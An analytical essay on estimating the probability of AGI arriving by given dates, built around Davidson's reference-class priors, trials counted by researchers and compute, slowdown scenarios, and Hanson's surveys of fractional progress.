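AGI could automate nearly all the mental work that people do. Davidson therefore also compares it with technological developments that transformed work and society, and suggests that there have been two: the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. AGI is only one of the technologies that might bring about another such transformation, so the chance of AGI in a given year should be no higher than the chance of any such transformation that year.

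Two transformations in 10,000 years average one every 5,000 years, which would give AGI at most a 0.3% chance of arriving between 2021 and 2036. Davidson instead assumes that the chance of a transformation in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress. If technology improves by 2% in one year and by 1% in another, a transformation is twice as likely in the first year. Progress was so slow for most of history that he estimates all the progress made up to 1957 would have taken only 80 to 260 years at the 1957 pace. Two transformations in 80 to 260 years give a chance of between 1/40 and 1/130 that one would occur in 1957.

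This assumption raises the yearly chance by a factor of 38 to 125, more than any other step in the argument. It is somewhat plausible, because a transformative technology must come from new techniques, and people in 5000 BC were developing few of them. But growth is fast today largely because of the Industrial Revolution, so it may be weak evidence of how close the next transformation is.

The record since 1957 is weak evidence for a rate of 1 in 130 a year over 1 in 40, unless one counts the computer as a transformation on the scale of farming. The chance of no transformation from 1957 through 2020 was 61% at the lower rate and 20% at the higher.

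Estimates of ancient progress are also uncertain. In the notes to the full study, published by Open Philanthropy, Davidson explains that he used income per person in France for a related calculation. He expects this to understate ancient progress, which often led to a larger population instead of a richer one. If ancient progress was greater than he estimated, his scaling gives a lower chance for modern years.

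Even if the scaling were exactly right, two cases would be too few to determine a rate precisely. If transformations occur at random, the usual 95% interval for a count of two runs from a long-run average of about 0.24 to 7.2 over the same amount of progress. Davidson's 1/130 could then be as low as 1/1,070 or as high as 1/36.

Writers also disagree about which events to count. *The next technological revolution could come this century* adds the rise of Homo sapiens to Davidson's two cases and concludes that the record is consistent with another revolution this century. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* considers a more extreme future, with AI that can do almost anything people can, similarly capable robots, and better materials and manufacturing. It ranks this above both farming and industry, so the only precedent is the emergence of Homo sapiens. No earlier technology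 would then be comparable, and the class would give no rate. Davidson acknowledges that there may be no comparable examples and gives the class only moderate weight. He prefers a first-trial probability of at most 1/100 in his summary and gives 1/130 as the upper limit in the full study.

### Other technologies that researchers are pursuing

If a serious field's efforts are a reason to expect AGI, the same reasoning applies to other ambitious technologies that serious fields are pursuing. A forecaster who gives each of them a high chance will predict far more breakthroughs than recent decades have produced. Davidson uses this to cap the estimate for AGI. He supposes that researchers were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and he expects fewer than 0.5 of them, on average, to arrive within ten years.

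If all ten are equally likely, each has at most a 5% chance in the decade. For a goal that researchers have pursued without success for 64 years, a 5% chance over the next ten years corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/127. Davidson caps this probability at 1/100. If he expects fewer than 0.25 arrivals rather than fewer than 0.5, the same calculation gives 1/327, and his stricter cap is 1/300.

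This argument is a useful check on any method that starts from the mere fact that people are trying, but it limits only the expected total. A forecaster could give AGI a 20% chance for the decade and the other nine technologies 3% each and still expect only 0.47 arrivals. The cap applies to AGI only if AGI is no more likely than the others, and whether it is more likely is part of what the forecaster is trying to estimate. The list of ten is also somewhat arbitrary, and with twenty technologies the same argument would halve the chance allowed for each. Davidson considers the class highly relevant in principle but puts very little trust in the numbers.

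### Notable mathematical conjectures

The best data come from the class that Davidson considers least informative. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, investigated how long notable mathematical conjectures stay open. It used conjectures that nobody had picked for their difficulty, which avoids some of the selection bias in a list of famous successes. It found that an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year. If that rate is constant, half would still be open after 118 years.

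Davidson uses 1/170 as the first-trial probability for AGI, and updating on 64 years of failure gives a 6% chance by 2036 and 25% by 2100. One could argue that he discounts for failure twice, because AI Impacts' rate may already describe conjectures that have been open for decades. If so, the rate applies directly to a goal that has been open since 1956, and the chances are 9% by 2036 and 38% by 2100.

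Davidson's doubt that a proof resembles AGI is a larger problem, since one person can produce a proof, and it needs no factories or data centres. One of the academic reviewers, however, thought the data relevant to how often breakthroughs happen, even though resolving a conjecture is neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI. The reviewer added that the frequency depends heavily on what counts as a breakthrough.

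### How Davidson reaches 1 in 300

The table brings the four classes together, with one trial per calendar year since 1956.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of scientific fields | 1/1000 to 1/50 | 1.5% to 12% | 7% to 41% | Most |
| Transformative technologies | At most 1/100 | At most 9% | At most 33% | Some |
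| Other technologies now pursued | At most 1/100 | At most 9% | At most 33% | Little |
| Mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% | 25% | Least |

Davidson combines these by judgment rather than by formula. He takes the lower limit of 1/1000 from the ambitious goals and reduces their upper limit from 1/50 to 1/100 to stay within the two caps. Within this range he chooses "~1/300, perhaps higher". This is close to the geometric mean of the two limits, 1/316, and equals his conservative estimate for ambitious goals. It gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 and 18% by 2100. His final estimates of 8% and 20% are higher mainly because he also accounts for the growth in research effort.

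Seen from 1956, the date of even odds is the end of 2055 at 1/100, of 2255 at 1/300 and of 2955 at 1/1000. Few people in 1956 would have had a firm opinion about which of these was right. Davidson says that one could reasonably differ from his numbers by at least a factor of three in either direction. Varying 1/300 by that factor gives a chance of between 1.6% and 8.9% by 2036. A yearly chance of 1 in 200 is well inside this range, so his evidence does not count against it, but gives no particular reason to prefer it.

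### The reference-class problem

Every event belongs to many reference classes, which usually give different base rates. An insurer estimating the chance that a 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons will die this year could use the death rate for women her age, smokers, marathon runners or people in her town. The narrowest group, people who share all these traits, would be the most relevant but may be too small to be useful. For AGI, the narrowest class is attempts to build AGI, and it contains only one attempt, which is unfinished.

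Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. It is an obvious difficulty for frequentists, who define a probability as a frequency within some class. Alan Hájek, a philosopher who reviewed Davidson's study, argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the main rival accounts of probability face it too. His answer was to treat conditional probability as the basic notion. The probability of success given that a project is an ambitious research goal can then differ from the probability given that it is an ancient dream, without contradiction. This explains why the numbers differ, but not which of them a forecaster should act on.

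In Davidson's model, disagreement between reference classes also affects how much failures should lower the estimate, a point he credits to Hájek and Jeremy Strasser in his notes, which are on Open Philanthropy's site. If AGI clearly belonged to one class whose members were all about equally difficult, the forecaster could be confident in the starting rate and choose more virtual successes. With several loosely related classes, she should choose fewer, so that failures lower her estimate more. If she starts from 1/300, 64 failures lower her estimate to 1/364 with one virtual success and to 1/428 with half of one.

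Reviewers of the study suggested several other classes, which Davidson lists without working out their first-trial probabilities. One consists of extremely hard ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. People have achieved only the last. If they had pursued all six since 5000 BC, that would make about 42,000 years of ambition with one success. Weighting years by technological progress reduces the period up to 1956 to 139 modern years for each ambition, and the total, including later years, to about 1,170.

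The reviewers also suggested counting the years from the first idea of a technology to its realisation. Their examples were flight, which took roughly 2,300 years from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers, and computers, which took roughly 100 years from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing. The next table uses each wait as the time needed to reach a 50% chance of success, and compares these reference classes with some of Davidson's own.

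| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI from 2021 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ancient ambitions, all years equal | 1/42,000 | 0.04% |
| Transformative technologies, all years equal | 1/5,000 | 0.3% |
| Flight, from the ancient Greeks | 1/2,300 | 0.7% |
| Ancient ambitions, weighted by progress | 1/1,170 | 1.3% |
| Mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 6% |
| Computers, from Babbage | 1/101 | 9% |
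| Transformative technologies, weighted by progress | 1/130 to 1/40 | 8% to 13% |

The highest figure is about 350 times the lowest. Much of the difference comes from how ancient years are treated, since weighting by progress raises the chance from ancient ambitions about 34-fold and the chance from transformative technologies at least 24-fold. A forecaster who accepts the weighting can rule out the very low figures more easily than one who doesn't. Some of the ancient ambitions, such as soothsaying, may also be physically impossible, whereas we know from human brains that matter can be arranged to think at a human level. That is a good reason to give this class of ambitions little weight, though it doesn't come from the historical record.

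Reviewers also suggested the growth of the world economy as a guide. Karnofsky describes an extrapolation of long-run economic history in which growth becomes explosive between 2043 and 2065. If AGI had even odds of arriving by the middle of that period, its average yearly chance from 2021 would be about 1 in 50, higher than almost every figure in the table. Karnofsky gives reasons not to rely heavily on the extrapolation, such as the fairly steady growth of the past 200 years.

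He also shows how much the prior that this century is the most important in history can vary. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries to consider. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the prior for any one century is below 1 in 10 million. But if there is a 10% chance that a lasting, galaxy-wide civilisation begins within the next 100 centuries, the chance that it begins in a given one of them is about 1 in 1,000. So even for the same long future, the prior can differ by a factor of 10,000 depending on which centuries one compares.

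### The dispute over the outside view

Defenders of the outside view can cite evidence that detailed plans mislead the people who make them. In a 1994 study by the psychologist Roger Buehler and colleagues, students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took 56. A plan covers only the steps that the planner can foresee, but the time earlier projects took includes delays that nobody expected. AI researchers may also underestimate how long their work will take, especially if they haven't yet discovered the remaining obstacles.

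Hanson has long applied this reasoning to AI. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008) he treated the arrival of farming and industry as two sudden increases in the growth rate of the world economy. A third increase of similar size would shorten the economy's doubling time from about 15 years to between a week and a month. A forecaster who relies on the historical record can therefore still expect a future very different from the present.

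Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who debated Hanson, replied in a 2010 essay that the outside view works when the new case resembles the old ones in whatever causes the outcome. One student's thesis is much like another's, and the same distractions delay both. The timing of farming, industry and human-level AI has no common cause like this, so grouping them already assumes a theory about what matters. Yudkowsky also complained that people use the outside view to end arguments. Each side picks a reference class that suits it and refuses to examine the details that might show whose class is better.

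In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected to the term because people apply it not only to reference classes but also to extrapolated trends, deference to experts and distrust of anything that sounds strange. The success of reference classes in forecasting experiments is not evidence for those other methods. He advised people to say which method they are using.

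The track record of AI forecasts shows why this advice helps. Sceptics sometimes argue that people have always predicted human-level AI would arrive soon, so current forecasts are probably wrong too. This argument uses past forecasts as its reference class. Karnofsky draws on a historical review which found that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that few experts afterwards saw human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. If that is right, the class contains only one clear period of over-optimistic forecasts, which is weak evidence about forecasts made by other people with other methods half a century later.

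A similar disagreement concerns whether technologies advance in sudden jumps. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* starts from the historical record, in which single advances worth more than ten years of earlier progress are rare on the measures people care about. It then considers arguments that AGI is different and finds them unconvincing, though not decisively so. But a table in *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* covers the histories of whole technologies and identifies a big jump in aviation with the Wright brothers, a medium one in cryptography, plausibly with the one-time pad, a small one in cycling with the invention of the bicycle's forerunner, and probably none in ceramics or film. Jumps look rarer when one counts advances along a measured trend than when one counts technologies that ever had a jump.

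Yudkowsky is right that a statistic cannot be evidence of its own relevance, and Davidson's weights are judgements about what AGI has in common with other projects. But Hanson's side can fairly reply that an inside view needs similar judgements, and usually more of them. The choice of class also matters less when classes with different flaws give similar rates. Three of Davidson's four classes allow a first-trial probability of 1/170, and the strictest version of the cap from other technologies allows 1/300. That is some support for a rate of this size, but it depends heavily on leaving out other classes, as the ancient ambitions show.

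### Very low estimates

Some sceptics put the chance far below anything in Davidson's range. In November 2025, one sceptic on an online forum lowered an estimate of the chance of AGI by the end of 2032. The earlier figure, 0.1%, came from the supposed odds of a third-party candidate winning a US presidential election, which seemed to the sceptic significantly more likely than AGI. The sceptic then found that in 2016 the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight had given Evan McMullin, an independent, a 1 in 5,000 chance of becoming president. The sceptic lowered the AGI estimate to "significantly less" than 0.02% and applied the same limit to the end of 2034.

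A 0.02% chance over the nine years from 2026 to 2034 averages about 1 in 45,000 a year. Davidson's model, updated only on the failures to build AGI so far, produces a rate this low only if someone in 1956 would have given AGI just a 50% chance of arriving within the next 45,000 years. The only class in the table with a comparable rate is ancient ambitions with all years counted equally.

Another participant objected that elections and AGI are unrelated, so better odds on one should not change the odds on the other. The sceptic answered that the underlying intuition had not changed, and that the comparison only translated it into a number other people could understand. This is a reasonable use of a comparison, but it means that the record of elections provides no evidence about AI. The number also depends on an arbitrary assumption by the site's founder, Nate Silver. McMullin won only in simulations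 where neither major candidate had a majority in the Electoral College, and Silver assumed a 10% chance that the House of Representatives would then choose him. The sceptic also thought AGI by 2034 less likely than being struck by lightning within nine years, a chance of 1 in 135,000, which lowers the limit by another factor of 27.

Experiments on confidence are a reason to distrust such small probabilities. People who say they are 99% sure of their answers to true-or-false questions are wrong about 20% of the time, and those who claim only a one-in-a-million chance of error are wrong about 5% of the time. To justify a probability of 1 in 5,000, a forecaster should be able to make 5,000 equally difficult predictions about technology and get only about one wrong. Even experts have a poor record when they predict that something will not happen soon. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that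 people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903.

A forecaster can justify giving a lottery ticket less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning, because the number of tickets is known and the draw is random. There is no such model for human-level AI, and a forecaster who gives it a tiny chance must also give a tiny chance to every route by which it might arrive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that building a mind as capable as a rat's is the hard part and the rest is a matter of scale, and an independent 10% chance that researchers build such a mind this century. This route alone then gives human-level AI a 1% chance this century.

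The argument from overconfidence applies equally to someone who is 99.98% sure that AGI will arrive by 2034, and it does not rule out a low estimate based on good evidence about the state of AI. But when an estimate is extreme, even a small doubt about the reasoning behind it can change it by a large factor. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI from 2026 to 2034 is 2.4%. If the sceptic gave a 5% chance to that model and 95% to the original figure of 0.02%, the combined estimate would be 0.14%, seven times as high. A forecaster who started from 1/300 and gave a 5% chance to the sceptic's figure would move only from 2.4% to 2.3%.

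## Counting research effort instead of calendar years

Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300 applies when he counts each calendar year as one trial, however much research took place in it. He also ran his model with each trial defined as a fixed amount of research effort. A year with *n* trials then has roughly *n* times the chance of a single trial, as long as the result is small, so the chance per year rises and falls with effort even if the chance per trial stays constant.

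### Researchers

Davidson's first conversion defines a trial by how fast research usually grows. The effective number of researchers in the United States rose by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, which he rounds to 4% in his summary. He assumes that 1/300 suits a field growing at this pace, so a 4% increase in AI researchers counts as one trial. A field that grows by 8% a year gets two trials a year, and one that grows by 2% gets half a trial.

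For AI, Davidson uses 11%, the average yearly growth in peer-reviewed AI papers over the two decades to 2019. That gives 11/4 = 2.75 trials a year. He writes 3.75 in his summary, but this must be a mistake, since 3.75 trials a year would give a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 and he reports 8%.

Faster growth also means more failed trials. At 2.75 trials a year, the 64 years up to the end of 2020 contain 176 failed trials, compared with 64 at one trial a year. Nearly tripling the number of trials therefore only roughly doubles the chance for 2021, from 1 in 364 to about 1 in 174.

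The growth rates are rough. Attendance at the largest AI conferences grew by 21% a year from 2011 to 2018, while one count of publications grew by only 3% a year over a similar period. Davidson's central estimate for 2036 could range from 3% to 11% depending on which rate is used. Doubling the assumed growth rate for a typical field to 8.6% cuts his 8% estimate to 5%. The higher rate may be justified, because his reference class of ambitious goals includes the atomic bomb project, whose workforce grew enormously within a few years. If 1/300 already reflects projects like this, adjusting it upwards for AI's fast growth counts the same thing twice, which Davidson says he tried to avoid.

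### Why percentages

Davidson counts percentage growth in a field's total researcher-years, rather than treating each researcher-year, the work of one person for one year, as a trial. He thinks a thousand more researcher-years achieve much less in a field that has already done 100,000, where they add just 1% to the total, than in a field that has done only a thousand, where they double it. Counting percentage growth requires two assumptions.

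One is diminishing returns. He uses a standard economic model of research,

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L* × *A*^*φ*

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is a constant. If *φ* were 1, an exponentially growing number of researchers would make technology improve at an ever faster percentage rate. In the twentieth century the number of researchers did grow exponentially, but technology improved at a roughly constant rate, so *φ* is probably below 1. It follows that technology is proportional to total researcher-years raised to the power 1/(1 − *φ*). If *φ* is 0.5, the power is 2, and every 1% increase in researcher-years improves technology by about 2%, however old the field is.

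Davidson also assumes that each 1% improvement in technology has the same chance of producing AGI. This doesn't follow from diminishing returns, and one could instead give the same chance to each absolute improvement. He prefers percentages because he doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the effort required. If he counted single researcher-years in an exponentially growing field, the forecast would concentrate around a particular date. It might make AGI much more likely after 50 years of research than after 30 or 70, and he doubts that anyone knows enough to make such a forecast.

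There is some evidence that increases in computation should be measured in percentages. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared the time horizons of different-sized models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes half the time. A given percentage increase in training computation lengthened the time horizon by about the same percentage across four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off among the largest models. They don't consider evidence from two families decisive. They also didn't test Davidson's other assumption, which is about how likely each further improvement is to bring human-level AI.

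Under his definition, a steady growth rate produces the same number of trials every year. A constant hazard is therefore compatible with a growing field if the growth rate doesn't change and the chance per trial is known.

### Computation

Davidson's second conversion counts growth in the computation used to develop the largest AI system so far. To relate this to growth in research, he used an OpenAI analysis of image classification. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 44, or about 5.5 halvings. He estimated that total researcher-years had roughly doubled in that time, so one doubling of research was worth about 5.5 doublings of computation, which he rounded to 5. He therefore treated 1% more research as equal to 5% more computation, and a trial as a 20% increase in computation. These increases compound, so two trials are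 a 44% increase.

Davidson also anchored the estimate to biology. If the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 10^24 in the first 30 years of life. His lifetime version gives even odds of AGI by the time someone uses that much computation to develop a single system. His evolution version puts even odds at 10^41 operations, an estimate for all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history. It ignores failed attempts that used fewer than 10^21 operations, about two weeks of one brain's activity. Davidson doesn't literally believe either version, and expects the lifetime figure to be too low and the evolution figure too high. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is about 500 times the lifetime figure, so researchers have passed that version's point of even odds without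 developing AGI.

### The results for 2036

The table gives Davidson's 2021 estimates of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

| Trials defined by | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Researchers | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Overall | 1% | 8% | 18% |

The 15% for computation is an average over the 20% conversion, the two biological versions and a method that spreads probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between 10^21 and 10^41 operations. The 20% conversion alone gives about 11%, and the even spread gives the highest figure, 22%.

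For the overall estimate, Davidson initially gave 30% weight to each definition of a trial and the rest to AGI being impossible. The failure to develop AGI by 2020 then reduced the weight on the more optimistic versions, which is partly why the overall estimate is 8% even though the version based on computation alone gives 15%.

The start date and the number of virtual successes matter more here than with calendar years, because more trials have failed. Halving the virtual successes lowers the high estimate for researchers from 15% to 9%, while starting the count in 2000 raises it to 25%. Davidson took both adjustments seriously and judged that they roughly cancel out.

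### His assumptions and what happened next

Davidson's overall estimate assumes that developers will spend $1 billion on computation for the largest system by 2036, up from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020, and that computation will become 100 times cheaper. He called the spending figure conservative. These assumptions imply a system trained with about 6.5 × 10^27 operations, 22,000 times as many as GPT-3. Training computation would grow 1.9-fold a year, or 3.4 trials.

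Actual growth has been much faster than Davidson assumed. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. It rose about 1,700-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, which was released in July 2025. That increase amounts to 41 trials in five years, whereas Davidson's assumptions allowed for 55 in sixteen years. If growth continued at fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest training run would reach the level he assumed for 2036 in early 2027. Around the end of 2029, it would reach the level implied by his most aggressive assumption, which was $100 billion of spending.

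Spending on a single run is closer to Davidson's figure but also well ahead of his schedule. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, based on Epoch AI's data, puts the cost of the most expensive run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times that of GPT-4 in 2023. That already exceeds the $100 million that Davidson used as his low assumption for 2036. Tenfold growth in a little over three years is about twofold a year. At that pace, if the most expensive run cost $200 million in mid-2026, one would cost $1 billion by late 2028. Epoch AI's own estimates of cost growth are higher, at 2.4-fold a year in an earlier study of 45 frontier models and 3.5-fold now.

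Davidson was nearly right about prices. If computation grows fivefold a year while costs grow 3.5-fold, computation becomes about 30% cheaper each year, compared with 25% in his forecast. His main error was underestimating how quickly companies would increase their spending.

The gap is even wider if one counts all of a company's spending on research computation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that was for the final training runs of released models, and the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Davidson would have preferred to count all the computation used in AI research, but he chose the largest system because it is easier to measure and forecast. By his preferred measure, one company had passed $1 billion twelve years early. Spending is still growing, and Epoch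 AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on computation is rising fourfold a year.

### A worked example

Suppose computation grows fivefold in a year. That equals ln 5 / ln 1.2, or 8.8, successive increases of 20%. If each increase is a trial with a 1/300 chance of producing human-level AI, the chance that year is 1 − (299/300)^8.8, or 2.9%, nearly six times a fixed annual chance of 1 in 200.

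This leaves out the failures, which accumulate just as quickly. Davidson starts counting from the computation that one dollar bought in 1956, and reaching GPT-3's level took 223 increases of 20%. If fivefold growth a year has continued since Grok 4, the total will be about 277 by the end of 2026. With one virtual success, the chance for 2027 is 8.8/(277 + 299 + 8.8), or 1.5%.

The example also relies on the conversion between researchers and computation, which comes from a single image-classification task. Davidson tried ratios of 1 and 10 as well as 5.

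| Computation equal to 1% more researchers | One trial | Trials a year at fivefold growth | Yearly chance before failures | Chance for 2027 after failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% more computation | 41 | 13% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 20% more computation | 8.8 | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 40% more computation | 4.8 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Before past failures are taken into account, the highest chance is eight times the lowest. Afterwards it is little more than twice the lowest, because a smaller trial means more failures in the past as well as more chances in the future. If the count starts in 1956, no ratio can raise the chance for 2027 above about 3%, because a fivefold increase is only about 3% of all the growth since then, measured in orders of magnitude. A later start date would remove this limit.

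Some omissions are harder to fix. The example gives no weight to human-level AI being impossible, and it leaves out everything except the largest training run. If nobody trained a larger system for a year, that year would contain no trials and its chance would be zero, even if researchers spent billions on better algorithms. The example also leaves out what the systems can do. Davidson admits that all his counts of researchers have a related fault, because they don't treat rapid growth in a field as a sign of good progress. People and money come to AI partly because earlier work succeeded, but the model counts them only as extra attempts.

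### When growth slows

The effect also works in reverse if growth in inputs slows. In 2025 the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours argued that the main inputs to AI progress could keep growing at their current pace until about 2028 to 2032, but probably not much longer. It expected the largest training runs of 2028 to cost about $10 billion. Another tenfold increase would require hundreds of billions, more than the annual profits of the largest technology companies at the time, and the one after that would require trillions.

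Growth also faces physical limits. On that forecast, AI chips would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need 40%. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, could comfortably produce five times as many, but producing 50 times as many would be very hard. The supply of talented researchers would also run out if their number had to double every one to three years. The organisation concluded that if AI capable of contributing to AI research doesn't arrive before growth slows, the chance of it arriving in any later year will be much lower. It gave roughly even odds of such AI arriving by around 2030.

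Suppose computation grows fivefold a year through 2030 and by 50% a year after that. By Davidson's measure, that is 8.8 trials a year through 2030 and 2.2 a year afterwards. The chance of human-level AI then falls from about 1 in 70 in 2030 to about 1 in 280 in 2031. Nearly all of that drop comes from the smaller number of trials, because the extra failures barely change the chance per trial. The chance for the decade from 2027 to 2036 is 7.8%, with about three quarters of it in the first four years. A fixed chance of 1 in 200 a year would give 4.9% for the same decade, spread almost evenly.

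Forecasters disagree about when the slowdown will come. Epoch AI thinks training computation and its cost will probably continue to grow through 2030. But it also found that longer training runs account for about a third of the increase in computation since 2018, and that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Removing a third of the orders of magnitude would reduce fivefold annual growth to 2.9-fold, or 5.9 trials a year. Developers could make up for this by using more chips.

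Whitfill and colleagues converted OpenAI's spending projections into amounts of computation, which imply that growth in computation will slow from about 2028. In their model, algorithms then also improve more slowly, because researchers need computation for their experiments. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If they are right, forecasters can't assume that progress in algorithms will make up for slower growth in computation.

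In an interview in July 2026, Ord doubted that the inputs would keep growing at the same rate. Some of the early growth came from companies spending more and redirecting existing chip capacity to AI, and neither can go on indefinitely. New factories take time to build, so each further tenfold increase may take longer than the last. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together used less than half of the world's AI computation at the end of 2025, so they have some room to take a larger share. But if they had half and took all the rest, their computation would only double, which is about five months of growth at a rate of fivefold a year.

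If the number of researchers levels off, the yearly chance declines more gradually, because the same people still add to the total. After long growth at 11% a year, the total equals about ten years of work by the current workforce. If the workforce then stays the same size, the first year adds 10% to the total (2.5 trials), the eleventh adds 5%, and the fifty-first adds less than 2%. Davidson considered a case in which the number of researchers grows at the typical rate until 2100 and then stays constant. In that case, the chance that AGI still doesn't exist after 10,000 years of effort is 51%, compared with 3% when every calendar year counts as a trial.

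### AI systems as researchers

All these counts are based on people doing the research. If an AI system does part of it, a forecaster has to decide how many researchers to count it as. Suppose AI tools double every researcher's output overnight. In a field growing by 11% a year, the next year's work adds 22% to the total instead of 11%, so it contains 5.5 trials instead of 2.75. The number of trials per year then falls back towards 2.75 as the total catches up with the higher output. AI assistance has to keep improving to raise the yearly chance permanently.

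Growth that had slowed because there weren't enough people could speed up again, because growth in computation also lets companies run more AI systems. 80,000 Hours estimated that available computation grew threefold a year, enough to run three times as many copies of a given model. If each copy counted as a researcher and the copies came to outnumber people, the research workforce would triple every year. That growth would count as 28 trials a year and give a yearly chance of about 9% before any reduction for failures.

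But a thousand copies of a system that writes good code may not do the work of a thousand researchers. Ord argues that coding may not be the main limit on AI research, which also requires people to choose experiments, notice conceptual problems and invent new designs. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the limit is computation for experiments, so extra researchers of any kind make no difference. Their model therefore rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without more hardware. In an appendix, they add human researchers to the model and find that a slowdown in computation growth has the same effect as before if growth in the number of researchers slows with it. Their forecast of a delay would be too pessimistic if AI labour keeps growing instead.

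A forecaster who counts AI systems as researchers must also avoid counting computation twice. The same chips can train a larger system or run copies of an existing one, so their growth can't count in full as both more computation and more researchers.

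## Estimating from the share of the task already done

The number of researchers and the amount of computation measure the effort put into AI rather than the progress made. A progress-based estimate starts from the share of the task already done. If researchers completed a share *f* of the task in the last *T* years, then at constant speed the whole task takes *T*/*f* years and the rest takes *T*/*f* − *T*. For example, a decorator who has painted a quarter of a house in three days needs twelve days in total, so nine more.

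A decorator painting a room can measure the painted area, see where the walls end and expect to work at about the same speed tomorrow. Forecasters of human-level AI disagree about how to measure the share of the task already done, where the task ends and whether the speed of progress will stay constant. Their estimates range from a few years to several centuries, even when they use the same formula.

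### Hanson's survey

Hanson did AI research from 1985 to 1993, before he became an economist. After attending a 2012 conference on probability in AI, he estimated in *AI Progress Estimate* that over the previous twenty years, the areas he knew best had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level abilities, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others at the conference who had been in the field for twenty years roughly agreed. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. Hanson concluded that at least a century probably remained.

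Over the next five years he put the same question to experts he met at conferences and other events. Melanie Mitchell estimated 5% for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation and Claire Cardie 20% for language processing. Aaron Dollar thought robotic grasping had come less than 1% of the way. Boi Faltings said computers had passed human level twenty years earlier in constraint satisfaction, which covers problems such as timetabling. The lowest answer, less than 0.5% for explanations that people can understand, implies a total of more than 4,000 years to reach human level.

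Hanson asked people to judge each field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier. Otherwise they could have defined the field in hindsight as the areas where progress had been great. The precaution is sensible, but the sample was only about 15 people whom he happened to meet.

Four of the nine respondents who gave an opinion thought progress was speeding up, according to the table in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, although its summary mentions only one. Three of the four answered in 2015 or 2016 and thought the acceleration had begun within the previous five years. Asking about twenty years of progress and assuming a constant speed gives little weight to such a recent change.

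In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson explained why he trusted these answers more than direct predictions. Someone who has worked on hard problems in one area for twenty years knows which obstacles remain, whereas a question about AI in general invites simple theories that leave out the difficulties. He pointed out that people give much later dates for when most workers will lose their jobs than for when computers will be able to do almost everything. This gap is a good reason to distrust direct predictions, but it doesn't show that an estimate of 5% progress is any better, since nobody can check what 5% of the way to human-level analogical reasoning looks like.

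In the same interview, Hanson rejected a fixed chance of 1 in 200 a year as too high for the near future. He expected many small advances rather than a single leap, which would make human-level AI much less likely in the next few years.

### Why the answers differ tenfold

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the formula to Hanson's respondents and to a larger 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. That survey asked how long people had worked in their area and how much of the distance to human-level abilities the area had covered in that time. Someone who answered ten years and 20% implied a total of 50 years, with 40 left in 2016 and 36 left in 2020. AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI would arrive when the median subfield reached human level.

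| Respondents | Number of responses | Median wait from 2020 | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey, 2012–2017 | About 15 | 372 years | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, all | 107 | 36 years | 2056 |
| Less than 10 years in the subfield | 69 | 24 years | 2044 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 years | 2106 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 years | 2162 |
| Answers about machine learning as a whole | 69 | 32 years | 2052 |
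| Answers about narrower subfields | 70 | 44 years | 2064 |

Differences in experience explain much of the gap. Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in their field, and the 2016 respondents with that much experience also implied a long wait, of 142 years. That group had only eight people, so the figure could easily have been much higher or lower.

When the estimated share is small, small differences in it also have large effects on the forecast. An estimate of 5% in 2012 implies the figure of 372 years. For a person with exactly twenty years in the field, 142 years corresponds to an estimate of 12%. Two experts could look at the same record, estimate 5% and 12%, and end up with forecasts 230 years apart.

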